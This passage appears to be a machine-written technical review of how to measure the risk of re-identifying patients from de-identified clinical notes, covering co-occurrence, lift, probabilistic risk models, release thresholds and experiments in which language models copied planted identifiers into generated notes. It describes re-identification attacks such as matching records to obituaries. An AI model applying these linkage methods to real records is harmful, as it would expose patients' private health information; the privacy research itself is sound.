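The upper limit holds because every note with both categories is also a note with the rarer one. The lower limit holds because two groups of notes must overlap if their shares add up to more than 100%. If 80% of notes contain a date and 70% contain a town, at least 50% contain both. In the ten-note example, with dates in 30% and towns in 20%, the joint share could be from 0% to 20%. If the two rates add up to 100% or less, the lower limit is zero, so we can't conclude from the rates alone that any note contains both.

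A reader can learn more if the study also reports the share of notes with any leak. In the original example, the category rates sum to 60% and 40% of the ten notes have a leak, so four notes account for six instances of a leaked category. Either two of those notes contain two categories each, or one contains all three.

### Whether leaks occur together more often than chance

Lift compares the observed joint frequency with the frequency to expect if the two categories leaked independently:

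lift = share of notes with both A and B ÷ (share with A × share with B).

A lift of 1 means that the categories occur together as often as expected by chance, and a higher value means that they occur together more often. In the original example, the lift is 0.10 ÷ (0.30 × 0.20) = 1.7 for dates and towns, 3.3 for names and dates, and 0 for names and towns. Ten notes are far too few for these values to mean much. Even if the leaks were independent, the one note with a name would have a 30% chance of also containing a date. In 1,000 notes with the same rates, a lift of 3.3 would mean that 100 notes contained both a name and a date, compared with the 30 expected if the leaks were independent, and that difference would be hard to attribute to chance.

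Lift can be high even when one leak does not cause another. Suppose half the notes in a collection are long letters, of which 20% leak a name and 60% leak a date, independently of each other. The other half are short notes that leak nothing. Across the whole collection, 10% of notes leak a name and 30% leak a date, so we would expect 3% to leak both by chance. The actual share is 6%, which gives a lift of 2, but only because the collection mixes two kinds of note. Calculating lift for the letters alone gives 1, as expected for independent leaks.

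Lift is also a poor guide to how many patients are exposed. It cannot exceed 1 divided by the larger of the two categories' rates. If 90% of notes contain a date, 90% contain a town, and the two occur independently, the lift is 1 even though 81% of notes contain both. If two categories each occur in only one note in 10,000, and it is the same note, the lift is 10,000. The joint frequency matters more for privacy, and lift is mainly useful for finding out why that frequency is high.

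### Co-occurrence across a patient's notes

A reader who can tell which notes belong to the same patient can combine the information in them. Released notes often carry a common patient code for research, and consistent surrogates can also link a patient's notes. Co-occurrence is then measured per patient, as the share of patients whose notes together contain two or more categories of identifier.

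In the version of the example where the leaks are spread out, the ten notes come from five patients, two from each. Notes 1 and 2 belong to one patient, notes 3 and 4 to a second, notes 5 and 6 to a third, and the last four notes, which leak nothing, to the other two. No single note contains two categories, but the first patient's notes together reveal a surname and a date. Co-occurrence is therefore 0% by note but 20% by patient, or one patient in five.

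The difference grows with the length of the record. If 5% of notes leak a date, 2% leak a town, and all leaks are independent, only one note in 1,000 leaks both. For a patient with 20 notes, the chance that the record still contains at least one date is 64%, at least one town 33%, and both about 21%.

Several values of the same category can also identify a patient, and a count of categories misses this. In the Montreal data of El Emam and colleagues, hardly anyone was unique by postal code in a single year. But 17.4% were unique by their postal codes in two different years, and about 43% by their postal codes over eleven years, even though nearly half the population never moved in that time. The first three characters of the postal code, combined with sex and month and year of birth, carried a low risk for one year of data but made close to 40% of people unique over five years. If a patient's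 notes leak three successive home towns, they reveal only one category, but few other people will have lived in the same three places. *Enabling Genomic-Phenomic Association Discovery without Sacrificing Anonymity* (Heatherly, Loukides and colleagues, 2013) cites research in which the pattern of a patient's hospital visits could also identify the patient.

### Why some combinations matter more than others

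All these measures give every category the same weight, as does a rule that any two leaked quasi-identifiers are enough to identify a patient. In practice, how well a detail identifies someone depends heavily on its value. Koot and colleagues found a four-digit postal code with only two residents, in a new development in Rotterdam's harbor, so postal code and sex were enough to identify either of them. Elsewhere the same two details typically left thousands of candidates. Even full names vary in how well they identify someone. El Emam, Jabbouri and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluating Common De-Identification Heuristics for Personal Health Information*, found 298 entries for "John Smith" in Ontario's telephone directory, while the town "Ottawa" and the occupation "Mayor" identify one person without any name.

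Some details overlap. A ZIP code usually makes the county redundant, and a birth year adds little to an age. A note with both details in such a pair is barely more revealing than a note with one.

A count of identifier categories also doesn't measure how much a combination discloses. A note with a patient's name next to a diagnosis reveals something private to anyone who reads it, while a note with an admission date and a discharge date reveals little until someone links the dates to a person. Both notes score one, because a diagnosis is not a listed identifier and the two dates belong to the same category.

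A detail's usefulness to an intruder also depends on whether outsiders can find it elsewhere. Simon and colleagues observe that the least sensitive details often create the most risk, because outsiders can find age, sex and place of residence in voter lists or commercial databases but rarely have access to psychiatric diagnoses. The Ontario researchers tested whether an intruder could use public sources to build a list of names with matching details. They could not build one for the whole population, but they could for doctors and lawyers, whose professional bodies publish their members' names. A birth date therefore creates more risk in a note that also says the patient is a lawyer.

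Clinicians' names often inflate counts. "Dr. Anand" and an admission date look like a name and a date occurring together, but the name is not the patient's. It can still narrow the search to one doctor's patients. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* (Behre, Kesztyüs and colleagues, 2026) includes the treating physician in a group of particularly risky quasi-identifiers, along with diagnosis, admission date, length of stay, birth date, sex and ZIP code. Under the proposed procedure, the data holder grades the group's influence on risk from 0 to 3. This grade reflects differences that a plain count ignores, but it is based on judgment rather than the number of people who fit the details.

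A fine-tuned model can also combine details from several patients in one note. A note with one patient's surname and another's admission date counts as containing two copied categories, but the combination may not match any patient. Co-occurrence narrows the search for a patient only if the details all came from that patient's notes, so the checker needs to record the source of each match as well as its category.

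## Turning counts into a probability of re-identification

A hospital may not be able to decide whether to release its de-identified notes just from knowing that 2% of them contain both a name and a date. Under expert determination, someone has to judge whether the risk of identifying a patient is "very small", and a probability is more useful for this than a count of leaks. Scaiano and colleagues built a model that estimates this probability from recall. It starts with the chance that a document leaks enough to identify the patient, then accounts for the chance that a reader recognizes the leaked details as real and the chance that anyone tries to identify a patient.

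### Direct identifiers

The model treats one leaked direct identifier as enough to identify the patient. For each category, such as names or telephone numbers, the analyst needs two figures: w, the share of documents that contain the category, and r, its all-or-nothing recall. The chance that a document leaks the category is w(1 − r), which is simply the occurrence rate. The chance that it leaks at least one category is

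1 − ∏(1 − w(1 − r)),

where ∏ means multiplying together the terms for all the categories.

Suppose every document contains a name, 80% contain a record number and 30% contain a telephone number. All-or-nothing recall is 0.95 for names, 0.98 for record numbers and 0.90 for telephone numbers. The chances that a document leaks each type are then 5%, 1.6% and 3%. The chance that nothing leaks is 0.95 × 0.984 × 0.97 = 0.907, so about 9.3% of documents leak at least one direct identifier.

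### Quasi-identifiers

In the model, re-identification through quasi-identifiers requires at least two different values to leak in the same document. The inputs are the average number of distinct values per document (n), the average number of times a document mentions each value (m), and the software's recall over all quasi-identifier mentions (r). A value stays hidden only if the software finds all m mentions, which has probability r^m, so it leaks with probability 1 − r^m. If the n values leak independently with this same probability, the number of leaked values, X, follows a binomial distribution, and the risk is P(X ≥ 2).

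Take a document with five values, each mentioned twice, and a recall of 90%:

- A given value leaks with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.
- No value leaks with probability 0.81^5 = 0.35.
- Exactly one value leaks with probability 5 × 0.19 × 0.81^4 = 0.41.
- Two or more values leak with probability 1 − 0.35 − 0.41 = 0.24.

So software that finds nine out of ten mentions still leaves about a quarter of such documents with two exposed values. Scaiano and colleagues describe a less cautious version, which assumes that the software finds either every mention of a value or none. Under that assumption, the risk in the example would be 0.08. They prefer the cautious version because a document can refer to one hospital as "The Ottawa Hospital", "TOH" and "the general hospital in Ottawa", and software may find one form but miss another.

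### The effect of surrogates

If the software replaces identifiers with surrogates, an intruder also has to work out which values are real. The model allows for this by multiplying each leak probability by a factor h. The paper describes h both as the probability that an intruder can tell that a leaked value is real and as the probability that the value is "successfully hiding in plain sight", which is the opposite. Only the first definition makes sense in the formula. Scaiano and colleagues set h at 0.1 on the basis of earlier experiments with readers.

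In the worked example, h reduces the leak probability for each value tenfold, from 0.19 to 0.019, but the risk falls about seventyfold, from 0.24 to 0.0035, because the intruder has to recognize two leaks. Someone who mistook h for the chance that a leak stays hidden would multiply by 0.9 instead and get a risk of 0.20.

Surrogates can make poor software look safe. Scaiano and colleagues give the example of a direct identifier that appears in every document and has an all-or-nothing recall of 0.4. It leaks in 60% of documents, but multiplying by an h of 0.1 lowers the risk to 0.06. They doubt that h would stay at 0.1 with so many real values in the text, so they apply it only when recall is at least 0.9 for a direct identifier or 0.7 for quasi-identifiers. They chose 0.7 based on their judgment and what the hospital would accept. These cutoffs make the risk jump abruptly. With five values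 mentioned twice each, it is 0.02 at a recall of 0.70 and 0.84 at 0.69.

### Attempted attacks and uncertain inputs

For a public release, the analyst assumes that someone will try to identify patients. For a restricted release, the analyst multiplies the result by the probability of an attempt. The analyst estimates this probability subjectively, using checklists that cover the contract and the recipient's security and privacy practices, motives, and resources.

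Recall and the other inputs are estimates from a sample of documents, so the model also produces a confidence interval for the risk. It draws each input at random from a distribution around its estimate, calculates the risk, and repeats this many times. Recall varies much less between draws if it was measured on 1,000 documents rather than ten. The release passes only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below the threshold.

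### Where the thresholds come from

The thresholds for quasi-identifiers come from rules for publishing statistical tables. Under the "cell size of five" rule, a table must not show a group of fewer than five people. If five people share the details in a record, an intruder who picks one of them at random has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the rule corresponds to a probability of 0.2. Scaiano and colleagues list several such precedents.

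| Smallest group allowed | Highest probability | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | Some data holders |
| 5 | 0.2 | Many data holders; the Michigan test described below |
| 11 | 0.09 | Public releases of US health data |
| 20 | 0.05 | Public releases of Canadian and US patient data |

The analyst chooses among these according to how sensitive the data are, how much harm disclosure could do, and how far patients have consented.

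The threshold of 0.09 also applies to clinical trial reports. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes the reports that companies submit when seeking approval for a medicine, after the companies anonymize them. In its 2016 guidance, EMA recommended 0.09 as a conservative level, citing precedents for public releases of health data, but allowed companies to justify a different one. Under EMA's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024), which also cover submissions to Health Canada, companies must state both their threshold and the remaining risk. They may still describe risk as high, medium or low if they justify not calculating a number.

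These thresholds assume that an intruder guesses once and stops. *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* (El Emam, Dankar and colleagues, 2013) describes a Canadian broadcaster that obtained the government's database of suspected drug reactions, matched the record of a 26-year-old woman's death to an obituary, and then contacted her family. If four obituaries match a record, a random guess has a 25% chance of being right, but a journalist can telephone all four families. When the researchers modeled an intruder who checks every possible match, all the records of deaths in the database had a high risk of re-identification, although they thought the cost would deter most intruders.

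A threshold based on group size also means something different when applied to leaks. Under the rule of five, every patient shares their details with at least four others. In the model of Scaiano and colleagues, a risk of 0.2 for a public release without surrogates means that one document in five leaks two quasi-identifiers, and each of those patients counts as identified. An intruder would expect the same number of correct matches in both cases, but with leaks the risk falls entirely on a fifth of the patients. For public releases, EMA recommends using the maximum risk across all records, not the average. Under the model's assumptions, that maximum is 1 if even one document leaks two recognizable quasi-identifiers.

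For direct identifiers, Scaiano and colleagues compare the risk with a benchmark instead of a fixed number. The benchmark is the risk the model would give for software with an all-or-nothing recall of 0.95, tested on 220 documents that each contain every direct identifier. Earlier researchers had proposed 0.95 for recall by mention, so applying it to whole documents is stricter. The other two assumptions make the test easier to pass, because having every identifier in every document raises the benchmark risk and a small test set widens its confidence interval.

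### The Michigan test

Scaiano and colleagues tried the model on 120 documents from the University of Michigan Medical School. They drew 30 at random from the school's collection of more than 80 million, and took 30 each from social work notes, progress notes, and records of patients' histories and physical examinations. One expert marked the identifiers and a second reviewed the marks. The researchers then ran a rule-based tool on the documents without adapting it to them.

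| | Recall by mention | Plain leak rate (1 − recall) | Average risk in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct identifiers | 0.976 | 0.024 | 0.0074 |
| Quasi-identifiers | 0.876 | 0.124 | 0.0022 |

The researchers concluded that the risk was acceptably small because the upper confidence limits were below the benchmark for direct identifiers and below 0.2 for quasi-identifiers. They also concluded that their model would often give lower risk estimates than recall alone.

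That optimism depends heavily on h. The documents contained 957 mentions of quasi-identifiers, about eight each. If a typical document had four values mentioned twice, the formula would give a risk of 0.23 without h and 0.003 with it, before any allowance for the chance of an attack. Only the second would meet the 0.2 threshold. Many direct identifiers may likewise have leaked despite their low estimated risk. If h applied to all of them, a risk of 0.0074 would mean at least 7% of the documents leaked one.

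The model's developers had a commercial interest in it. El Emam, the senior author, founded and had a financial stake in Privacy Analytics, which makes de-identification software. Three other authors worked there.

### Independent misses

Both formulas assume that leaks are independent, but in practice they often cluster. When one leak is enough to identify a patient, clustering makes the formula overestimate the risk. In the set of ten notes used earlier, the occurrence rates for direct identifiers are 10%, 30% and 20%. From these rates, the formula gives a 50% chance that a note leaks at least one direct identifier, but only 40% of the notes do.

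When re-identification requires two leaks, clustering of leaks within documents can raise or lower the risk. Scaiano and colleagues tested their quasi-identifier formula on the i2b2 2006 corpus. It predicted that 47% of documents would leak two or more quasi-identifiers, and 37% did. They took this as evidence that the formula sets an upper bound. But a prediction of 47% implies an average of more than one leaked value per document, and when leaks are that common, clustering usually lowers the share of documents with two or more.

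When leaks are rare, the formula can instead underestimate the risk. Suppose 5% of values leak and documents contain an average of five values. The formula gives a risk of 2.3%. If half the documents contain ten values and the other half none, the true risk is 4.3%. The simulation lets the number of values vary between documents, but far less than this, so its estimate would be only about 2.6%.

Recognizing one leak can also help a reader recognize others. A reader who realizes that one town in a note is real may look for other places nearby. The model multiplies by h separately for each leak, which assumes that each is recognized independently. If recognizing one leak always exposed the others, the risk in the worked example would be 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.024, seven times the model's 0.0035.

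### One document per patient

The model assumes that each patient has only one document, but hospital patients often have dozens. Suppose a patient has ten linked notes like the one in the worked example, each with five different values. With surrogates, the risk is 0.35% for a single note, but the chance that the reader recognizes at least two real values across all ten notes is about 25%.

An analyst can avoid this error by treating all of a patient's notes as one long document. Scaiano and colleagues suggest something similar for trial reports, gathering everything about one participant into a "virtual document". Their Michigan figures, however, apply to single documents, not to a patient's whole record.

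### Equal weight for every leak

The model treats any two quasi-identifiers as enough to identify a patient, whether they are a birth date and a ZIP code or a state and a country. This assumption greatly overstates the risk for most pairs. Scaiano and colleagues defend it by citing research, including Golle's, in which the combination of birth date and postal code was unique for most people. But that pair is one of the most revealing, and Golle's figure of 63% also required the person's sex. With the year of birth instead of the full date, the figure was 0.2%.

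The same is true of many direct identifiers. In *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, 13 reports had leaks, but only one leaked a name that reviewers classed as a direct identifier.

The model can also understate the risk. Scaiano and colleagues acknowledge that one quasi-identifier may be enough to identify a patient with a very rare disease. They assume that an identifier the software has found and replaced carries no risk, and they don't count revealing details that were never on the list, such as an unusual accident. A document with no leaks therefore has a risk of zero in the model, even if a neighbor would recognize the patient.

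Some newer methods measure how much a document narrows down who the patient could be, instead of counting the identifiers left in it. In *PrivMeSA* (2026), a language model extracts details such as age, vital signs and symptoms from messages about a patient, and a program counts how many of 205,504 emergency patients match them. *PrivMeSA* treats ten or fewer matches as a re-identification risk, in line with a US Medicare rule against publishing data on groups of fewer than 11 patients.

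*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) simulates an attacker who ranks candidates for each document. It calibrates the attack on documents whose subjects are known, then produces a shortlist that will contain the right person in, say, 90% of cases. A hospital could hold back any note with a shortlist of three or fewer people. The length of the shortlist shows differences between documents that average recall hides, but the guarantee applies only to the attacker and candidate list tested. A new model or a new source of information requires a new calibration.

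### The chance of an attack

The probability of an attack is the hardest input to check. Behre and colleagues found so few published attempts to identify patients that they had to extend their literature review beyond medical data. A low estimate can make almost any release look safe, because the final risk cannot exceed the probability of an attack.

Ford and colleagues apply a version of the model to text with surrogates in a secure research environment. They multiply the chance of a leak, the chance that an attacker recognizes it, and the chance that the attacker gains access. They estimate the first at roughly 1% to 3%, based on the recall of the best software, and put the other two near zero. They conclude that the risk is extremely low. But their leak estimate uses recall per mention, so it understates the chance that a whole document leaks something. The third factor also considers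 only outsiders trying to get in, although approved researchers already have access and might recognize a patient by accident. Ford and colleagues also say that the risk from unusual combinations of details in free text cannot be quantified, because nobody knows which details a document contains until someone has read or processed it.

d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*, define an attack more broadly, to include accidental recognition and data breaches. Their study concerned Google searches, not medical notes, but it illustrates how much a threshold can depend on such assumptions. They started from the strictest published precedents and adjusted for errors in the data, the share of matches that an attacker could verify, the safeguards on the recipients, and the possibility of five separate teams attacking the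 data. This gave a limit of 0.47% for any one team. Their own team correctly identified 0.094% of the 98,501 people it targeted, at an average cost of €105 per match. The result was below the limit, but under some alternative assumptions, such as counting every uncertain match as correct, it was above.

### A re-identification test of a trial report

*Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* (Branson, Good and colleagues, 2020) tested the model's risk estimate against an actual attack. The study used a report on a trial of nepafenac, an eye drop, in people with diabetes having cataract surgery. A team from Privacy Analytics removed or generalized details until the upper confidence limit of the estimated risk was no more than 0.09. They estimated the risk by combining the model of Scaiano and colleagues with a calculation of how many people shared each set of details.

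A separate company, Good Research, then tried to identify the 500 participants who lived in the United States. Its analysts spent 145 hours searching social media, death records and other sources, and found six suspected matches, or about one every 24 hours. They had low confidence in all six, scoring each at 1 or 2 on a five-point scale. Nobody checked the matches. The manufacturer did not know the participants' names, so checking would have meant asking each trial site, and the researchers relied on the confidence scores instead. Even if all six were correct, the success rate would be 1.2%, well below 9%.

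Four of the six suspected matches came from death records, although only five participants in the trial had died. If those matches were correct, the risk was far higher for participants who died than for the rest, a difference the average does not show.

The result is stronger evidence that this report was well anonymized than that the model is accurate. A success rate below 9% is compatible with a true risk of 1% or of nearly zero, so the test cannot show whether the model's estimate was right. The analysts also bought no commercial data and, unlike a criminal, had to stay within the law. Trial reports normally identify participants by code and seldom contain names, so the test provides little evidence about the risk from direct identifiers left in hospital notes.

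The study was only partly independent of the people whose methods it tested. Its authors included El Emam, staff of Privacy Analytics, and staff of Novartis, whose subsidiary had sponsored the trial. The analysts at Good Research had no part in anonymizing the report and, according to Branson and colleagues, no stake in the outcome.

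## Experiments on notes generated from a real note

When a language model rewrites a real note, identifiers in the prompt can turn up in the output. Chuang and colleagues (preprint 2024, journal publication 2025) measured how often this happens with three models and three kinds of prompt. When one model was given whole notes, more than 85% of the notes it produced contained a place or a date, but it produced almost no dates when given only keywords. However, the study's co-occurrence figures are far lower than is possible given its occurrence rates, and it counted many strings that a hospital may legally leave in de-identified notes.

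### Planting identifiers in the source notes

The 9,817 discharge summaries came from MIMIC-III, an older release of the MIMIC database, and each had a single main diagnosis. Chuang and colleagues filled 27 kinds of placeholders with invented values and grouped these kinds into eight HIPAA categories. Their choice of values affects what the results mean.

| Category | Value inserted | Under Safe Harbor |
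|---|---|---|
| Dates | A four-digit year in place of each date | May usually stay |
| Dates | An age from 52 to 99 | May stay up to 89 |
| Places | A street address or city | Must go |
| Places | A US state or a country | May stay |
| Places | "Hospital", "University" or "Company" with the note's ID number | Not specifically listed, except for employers |
| Names | First, last or full names, drawn from 300 first names and 300 last names | Must go, except for hospital staff |
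| Names | Initials | Must go if they are the patient's |
| Numbers | Codes such as "mrn_123456" for a record number or "sn_1234567" for a device | Must go |

The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral 7B, a small model run locally, write new notes from each full summary, from its normalized version (without numbers or symbols) and from its keywords. A content filter blocked up to 13 of the GPT prompts. They report each category's occurrence rate as a share of 9,817 notes.

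### How often identifiers appeared

When Mistral received whole notes, 85.35% of its output notes contained a place, 87.45% a date and 10.40% a unique identifying number. When it received keywords, 29.73% contained a place and 0.02%, or two notes, contained a date. The GPT models generally had lower rates. For example, when GPT-4 received normalized notes, 1.66% of its output notes contained a name.

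Dates nearly disappear because keyword prompts contain no digits, so the model has no year to copy. Place names can remain in the prompts. Chuang and colleagues suggest deleting them before sending the keywords to the model, and expect this to produce notes without any identifiers. They could easily delete places because MIMIC's placeholders showed where every place was. A hospital starting from raw notes would first have to find the places, and software that misses "Alder Falls" when it de-identifies a note would miss it here too.

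### Co-occurrence figures that do not fit the rates

Chuang and colleagues also counted the notes that contained two, three or four categories of identifier. They report no such notes for keyword prompts.

| Prompt | Model | Two categories | Three categories | Four categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole note | GPT-3.5 | 270 (2.75%) | 7 (0.07%) | 1 (0.01%) |
| Whole note | GPT-4 | 490 (4.99%) | 9 (0.09%) | 1 (0.01%) |
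| Whole note | Mistral 7B | 567 (5.78%) | 13 (0.13%) | none |
| Normalized note | GPT-3.5 | 4 (0.04%) | none | none |
| Normalized note | GPT-4 | 2 (0.02%) | none | none |
| Normalized note | Mistral 7B | none | none | none |

For Mistral with whole notes, the table lists 580 notes (5.9%) with at least two categories. This count cannot be right if "two categories" has its ordinary meaning. Chuang and colleagues report places in 85.35% of the same notes and dates in 87.45%. These shares add up to 172.8%, so at least 72.8% of the notes, or about 7,150, must have contained both. That is twelve times the number in the table. Chuang and colleagues do not make this calculation.

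Every case of co-occurrence involved a name, and with whole notes every case also involved a date, so the counts may cover only notes that contained a name. But this doesn't remove the conflict, because most notes with a name and a date should also have contained a place, which would put them in the column for three categories. That column has 13 notes, compared with 567 in the column for two.

The figures would be consistent if the count covered only notes with a name and ignored places. Names were less common than unique identifying numbers, which appeared in 10.40% of Mistral's notes, so 5.9% is a plausible share for notes with both a name and a date. The results for normalized notes also fit this explanation. Mistral's output from these prompts had 144 notes with a name, and places were more common than names, yet the table shows no note with two categories. This explanation is a guess,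 because neither the method description nor the supplement mentions a rule that excludes places.

The share of Mistral's notes that combine two kinds of identifier is therefore at least 72.8%, not 5.78%. The danger is smaller than that figure suggests, because many of the pairs may consist of details that identify hardly anyone.

### What the search counted as a match

A generated note saying that a patient from Ohio first came to the hospital in 2021 could count as containing a place and a date, though Safe Harbor allows both the state and the year. Chuang and colleagues replaced every date with its year, so the 87.45% does not mean that Mistral's notes gave days of admission or birth. The places they counted include states, countries and made-up hospital labels as well as towns and street addresses. Discharge summaries often mention hospitals, but the study does not report how many of the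 places were hospitals.

The rate for dates is still a useful measure of copying. A model that repeats the year from a prompt would probably often repeat a full date if the prompt contained one. The result is therefore a reason to be cautious about using whole notes as prompts, even though the percentages overstate how often the notes in the experiment would have broken the Safe Harbor rule.

Short strings can also match by accident. If the model picks ages evenly between 52 and 99, an invented age has a one-in-48 chance of matching the source, and a two-digit number could also be a pulse rate. Most of the names were initials. A patient with the initials C.T. might match the abbreviation for a CT scan, depending on how the search treated periods and capital letters. Full names are much stronger evidence because there were 90,000 possible combinations. With normalized notes, 64 of Mistral's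 144 name matches were full names, which is 0.65% of all its notes.

The keyword results suggest that the search looked for the source note's own values rather than any text that resembled an identifier. When writing from keywords, Mistral would have had to invent any year it included, and a search for anything resembling a date would probably have flagged more than two of the 9,817 notes.

GPT-4's results on normalized notes suggest a looser search. The prompts were supposed to contain no digits, yet the search found unique identifying numbers in 0.25% of the output, telephone numbers in 0.11%, and a device identifier in one note. GPT-4 could not have copied a seven-digit serial number from a prompt without digits, and it is very unlikely to have guessed one. Either some digits survived normalization, or the search counted partial matches or numbers GPT-4 had made up.

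### The cost in usefulness

Chuang and colleagues tested whether the generated notes could replace real ones for training software that assigns diagnosis codes. They trained a classifier on generated notes and tested it on held-out real source notes. The scores below are micro-averages.

| Training notes | Score |
|---|---|
| Real notes | 0.746 and 0.754 |
| Generated by GPT-3.5 from normalized notes | 0.749 |
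| Generated by Mistral from whole notes | About 0.74 |
| Generated from keywords | About 0.71 |

The preprint gives two scores for real notes, one for notes with invented identifiers and one for notes with placeholders, but it lists them in opposite orders in two places. The lower score probably belongs to the notes with invented identifiers, since the researchers state that GPT-3.5's 0.749 beat that benchmark.

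Normalized notes look like the best compromise on these figures. They matched real notes on coding and had far fewer recorded co-occurrences than whole notes, while keywords scored about four points lower on coding. However, a rough account of the illness was enough for the coding task, because each note had one label and the labels covered only a few common conditions, such as heart failure and urinary tract infection.

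In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had language models rephrase on the order of a million MIMIC notes. The rephrased notes kept the core clinical information and worked well for coarse prediction tasks, but they lost the fine detail that diagnosis coding needs. Rephrasing a note in chunks preserved more of that detail but introduced more factual errors, because the model lacked the full context. The most common errors were misreadings of the clinical context. The models also confused the order of events, altered measurements and fabricated claims.

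Similarity to the source note is a poor guide to how useful a generated note is for coding. In Chuang and colleagues' experiment, the notes GPT-3.5 wrote from normalized text had the best coding score but a cosine similarity, a measure of shared vocabulary, of only about 0.55. Keyword notes had a similarity of about 0.69 but did worse on coding. High similarity can also be a privacy problem. Alshaikhdeeb and colleagues warn that long copied passages may contain a combination of treatments, drugs and tests unique to one patient.

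The evidence is weak for the study's other main claim, that source notes are more useful with invented identifiers than with placeholders. Notes generated from sources with invented identifiers gave better coding scores in six of nine comparisons. If neither kind of source were better and the comparisons were independent, invented identifiers would still give better scores in six or more of the nine about a quarter of the time.

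### Copying from a prompt and recall from training

The identifiers were invented for the experiment, so the models cannot have learned them during training. If "mrn_482913" appears in both the prompt and the output, the model copied it from the prompt. The experiment therefore measures only copying, provided that the search required an exact match.

It also means that the experiment provides no evidence about whether a model can recall a patient from its training data. Testing recall requires a prompt that omits the identifier being tested, as in the experiment by Ronaghi and colleagues, who compared patients inside and outside the training data. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, found that studies often confuse recall with completing a pattern from clues in the prompt. They repeated memorization tests in 32 languages and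 controlled for such clues. The models then reconstructed far fewer personal details, and Luo and colleagues conclude that the clues explain most reported leaks better than memorization does. Their tests were not specific to medical text and do not rule out recall by a model fine-tuned on clinical notes.

The results also do not give the probability of identifying a real patient. The invented names belong to no real person, and the random values do not combine the way real details do. A real patient's town, hospital and admission date are related, and some combinations are rare. The codes are also unlike anything in a normal chart, so a model might copy them more or less readily than real record numbers. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that their replacements may not represent the variety of real notes.

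### Tests on later models

All three models date from 2023 and are much less capable than those available at the end of 2026. A newer model might more reliably follow an instruction to omit identifiers, but it might also reproduce a long prompt more faithfully. Later experiments changed the task as well as the model, so their rates do not show how much of any improvement came from the model.

Hughes, Ma and Aletras (2024), in *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?*, gave models whole hospital records and asked for summaries. The records came from MIMIC-IV, a newer release of the database. GPT-4o had added an invented person's name, age, sex, race, birth date and address to each one. Most prompts included an instruction not to reveal personal information. Two doctors wrote private summaries of 74 records for comparison. The table gives the percentage of each type of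 detail that leaked into the summaries.

| Author of the summary | Names | Dates | Places | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 12.4 | 8.0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 16.3 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 26.4 | 0 |

Sex leaked most often, usually through "he" or "she", but Safe Harbor does not require removing it. The doctors leaked no names, dates or places, while every model leaked at least one of these. The ranking of the models is less certain, because the paper's discussion gives Llama a 12% rate for places, not 1%.

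These rates are much lower than Mistral's 85% for places, but a summary is shorter than a full note, so it has less room for identifiers. The instruction to protect privacy probably helped too, though Chuang and colleagues do not report whether their prompts contained such an instruction. These instructions can also lead a model to expose identifiers. In a summary of an asylum case, DeepSeek-Chat added a list of the details it had removed, including the person's first name and age.

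Hughes and colleagues also had people check two summaries of each of 100 documents, one by DeepSeek-Chat and one by a version of Llama that they had fine-tuned to write private summaries. The readers found identifiers copied from the source in five of the 100 pairs, and identifiers that were not in the source in 13. A search for anything that looks like an identifier would have counted both kinds, and most of what it found would have been invented.

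In *Not Fully Synthetic*, Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues tried to keep identifiers from reaching the model. Their program deletes every word that is not on a list of safe words or medical terms, and GPT-4o-mini fills the gaps. The program can therefore remove an unfamiliar town name without recognizing it as a town. The researchers tested five versions of the filter for leaks on the i2b2 2014 corpus, which contains 28,454 identifiers, and for usefulness on a coding task with the 50 most frequent diagnosis codes.

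| Filter | Original text kept | Identifiers left | Coding F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (real notes) | 100% | 28,454 | 0.71 |
| Safe words and medical terms | 61% | 35 | 0.62 |
| Same, after software removed names, dates and places | 59% | 31 | 0.64 |
| Same, with acronyms and mixed letter-number codes also removed | 57% | 8 | 0.62 |
| Safe words only, without states or occupations | 43% | 10 | 0.53 |
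| Same, with more words for occupations removed | 36% | 3 | 0.45 |

Thirty-five leaks can affect at most 35 of the corpus's 1,304 notes (2.7%). The study reports only total leaks, so readers cannot tell whether several were in the same note. The filter that kept 57% of the text balances privacy and F1 better than the strictest one, which left five fewer identifiers but reduced F1 from 0.62 to 0.45.

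None of the five versions leaked anything from MIMIC notes filled using Chuang and colleagues' method. The contrast with the i2b2 corpus, which uses realistic surrogates, suggests that labels such as "mrn_123456" are easier to filter out than real identifiers. A perfect score on these notes is therefore weak evidence that a hospital's own notes would be safe.

Filling the gaps also changed the patients' histories. One source note described a 45-year-old man who had not seen a doctor in over 20 years. In the new version he was 65 and had not seen one in over five years. The wrong age makes him harder to identify, but it also makes the note unreliable for research on individual cases.

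In a test, GPT-5.2, a more recent model, copied almost no phrases from real notes. For *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026), Lin, Nelson and colleagues generated 3,137 notes about invented clients of a housing agency. Each prompt contained invented facts about a client and, as examples of style, a few real notes from a pool of 146 that the researchers had redacted. The longest passage any generated note shared with its examples was eight tokens (words or parts of words). Of the 210,039 different ten-token sequences in the generated notes, only 13 also appeared in the agency's 63,142 real notes, and all 13 were stock phrases.

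This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 did not reproduce long passages, but little evidence about whether it would leak identifiers. A manual check had found no identifiers in the 146 examples, so the model had no names or addresses to copy from them. The test is also poorly suited to finding leaks, because a generated note could copy all five words of "Margaret Ellison, March 14, 2021" without sharing a ten-token sequence with the original.

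## Experiments on notes from fine-tuned models

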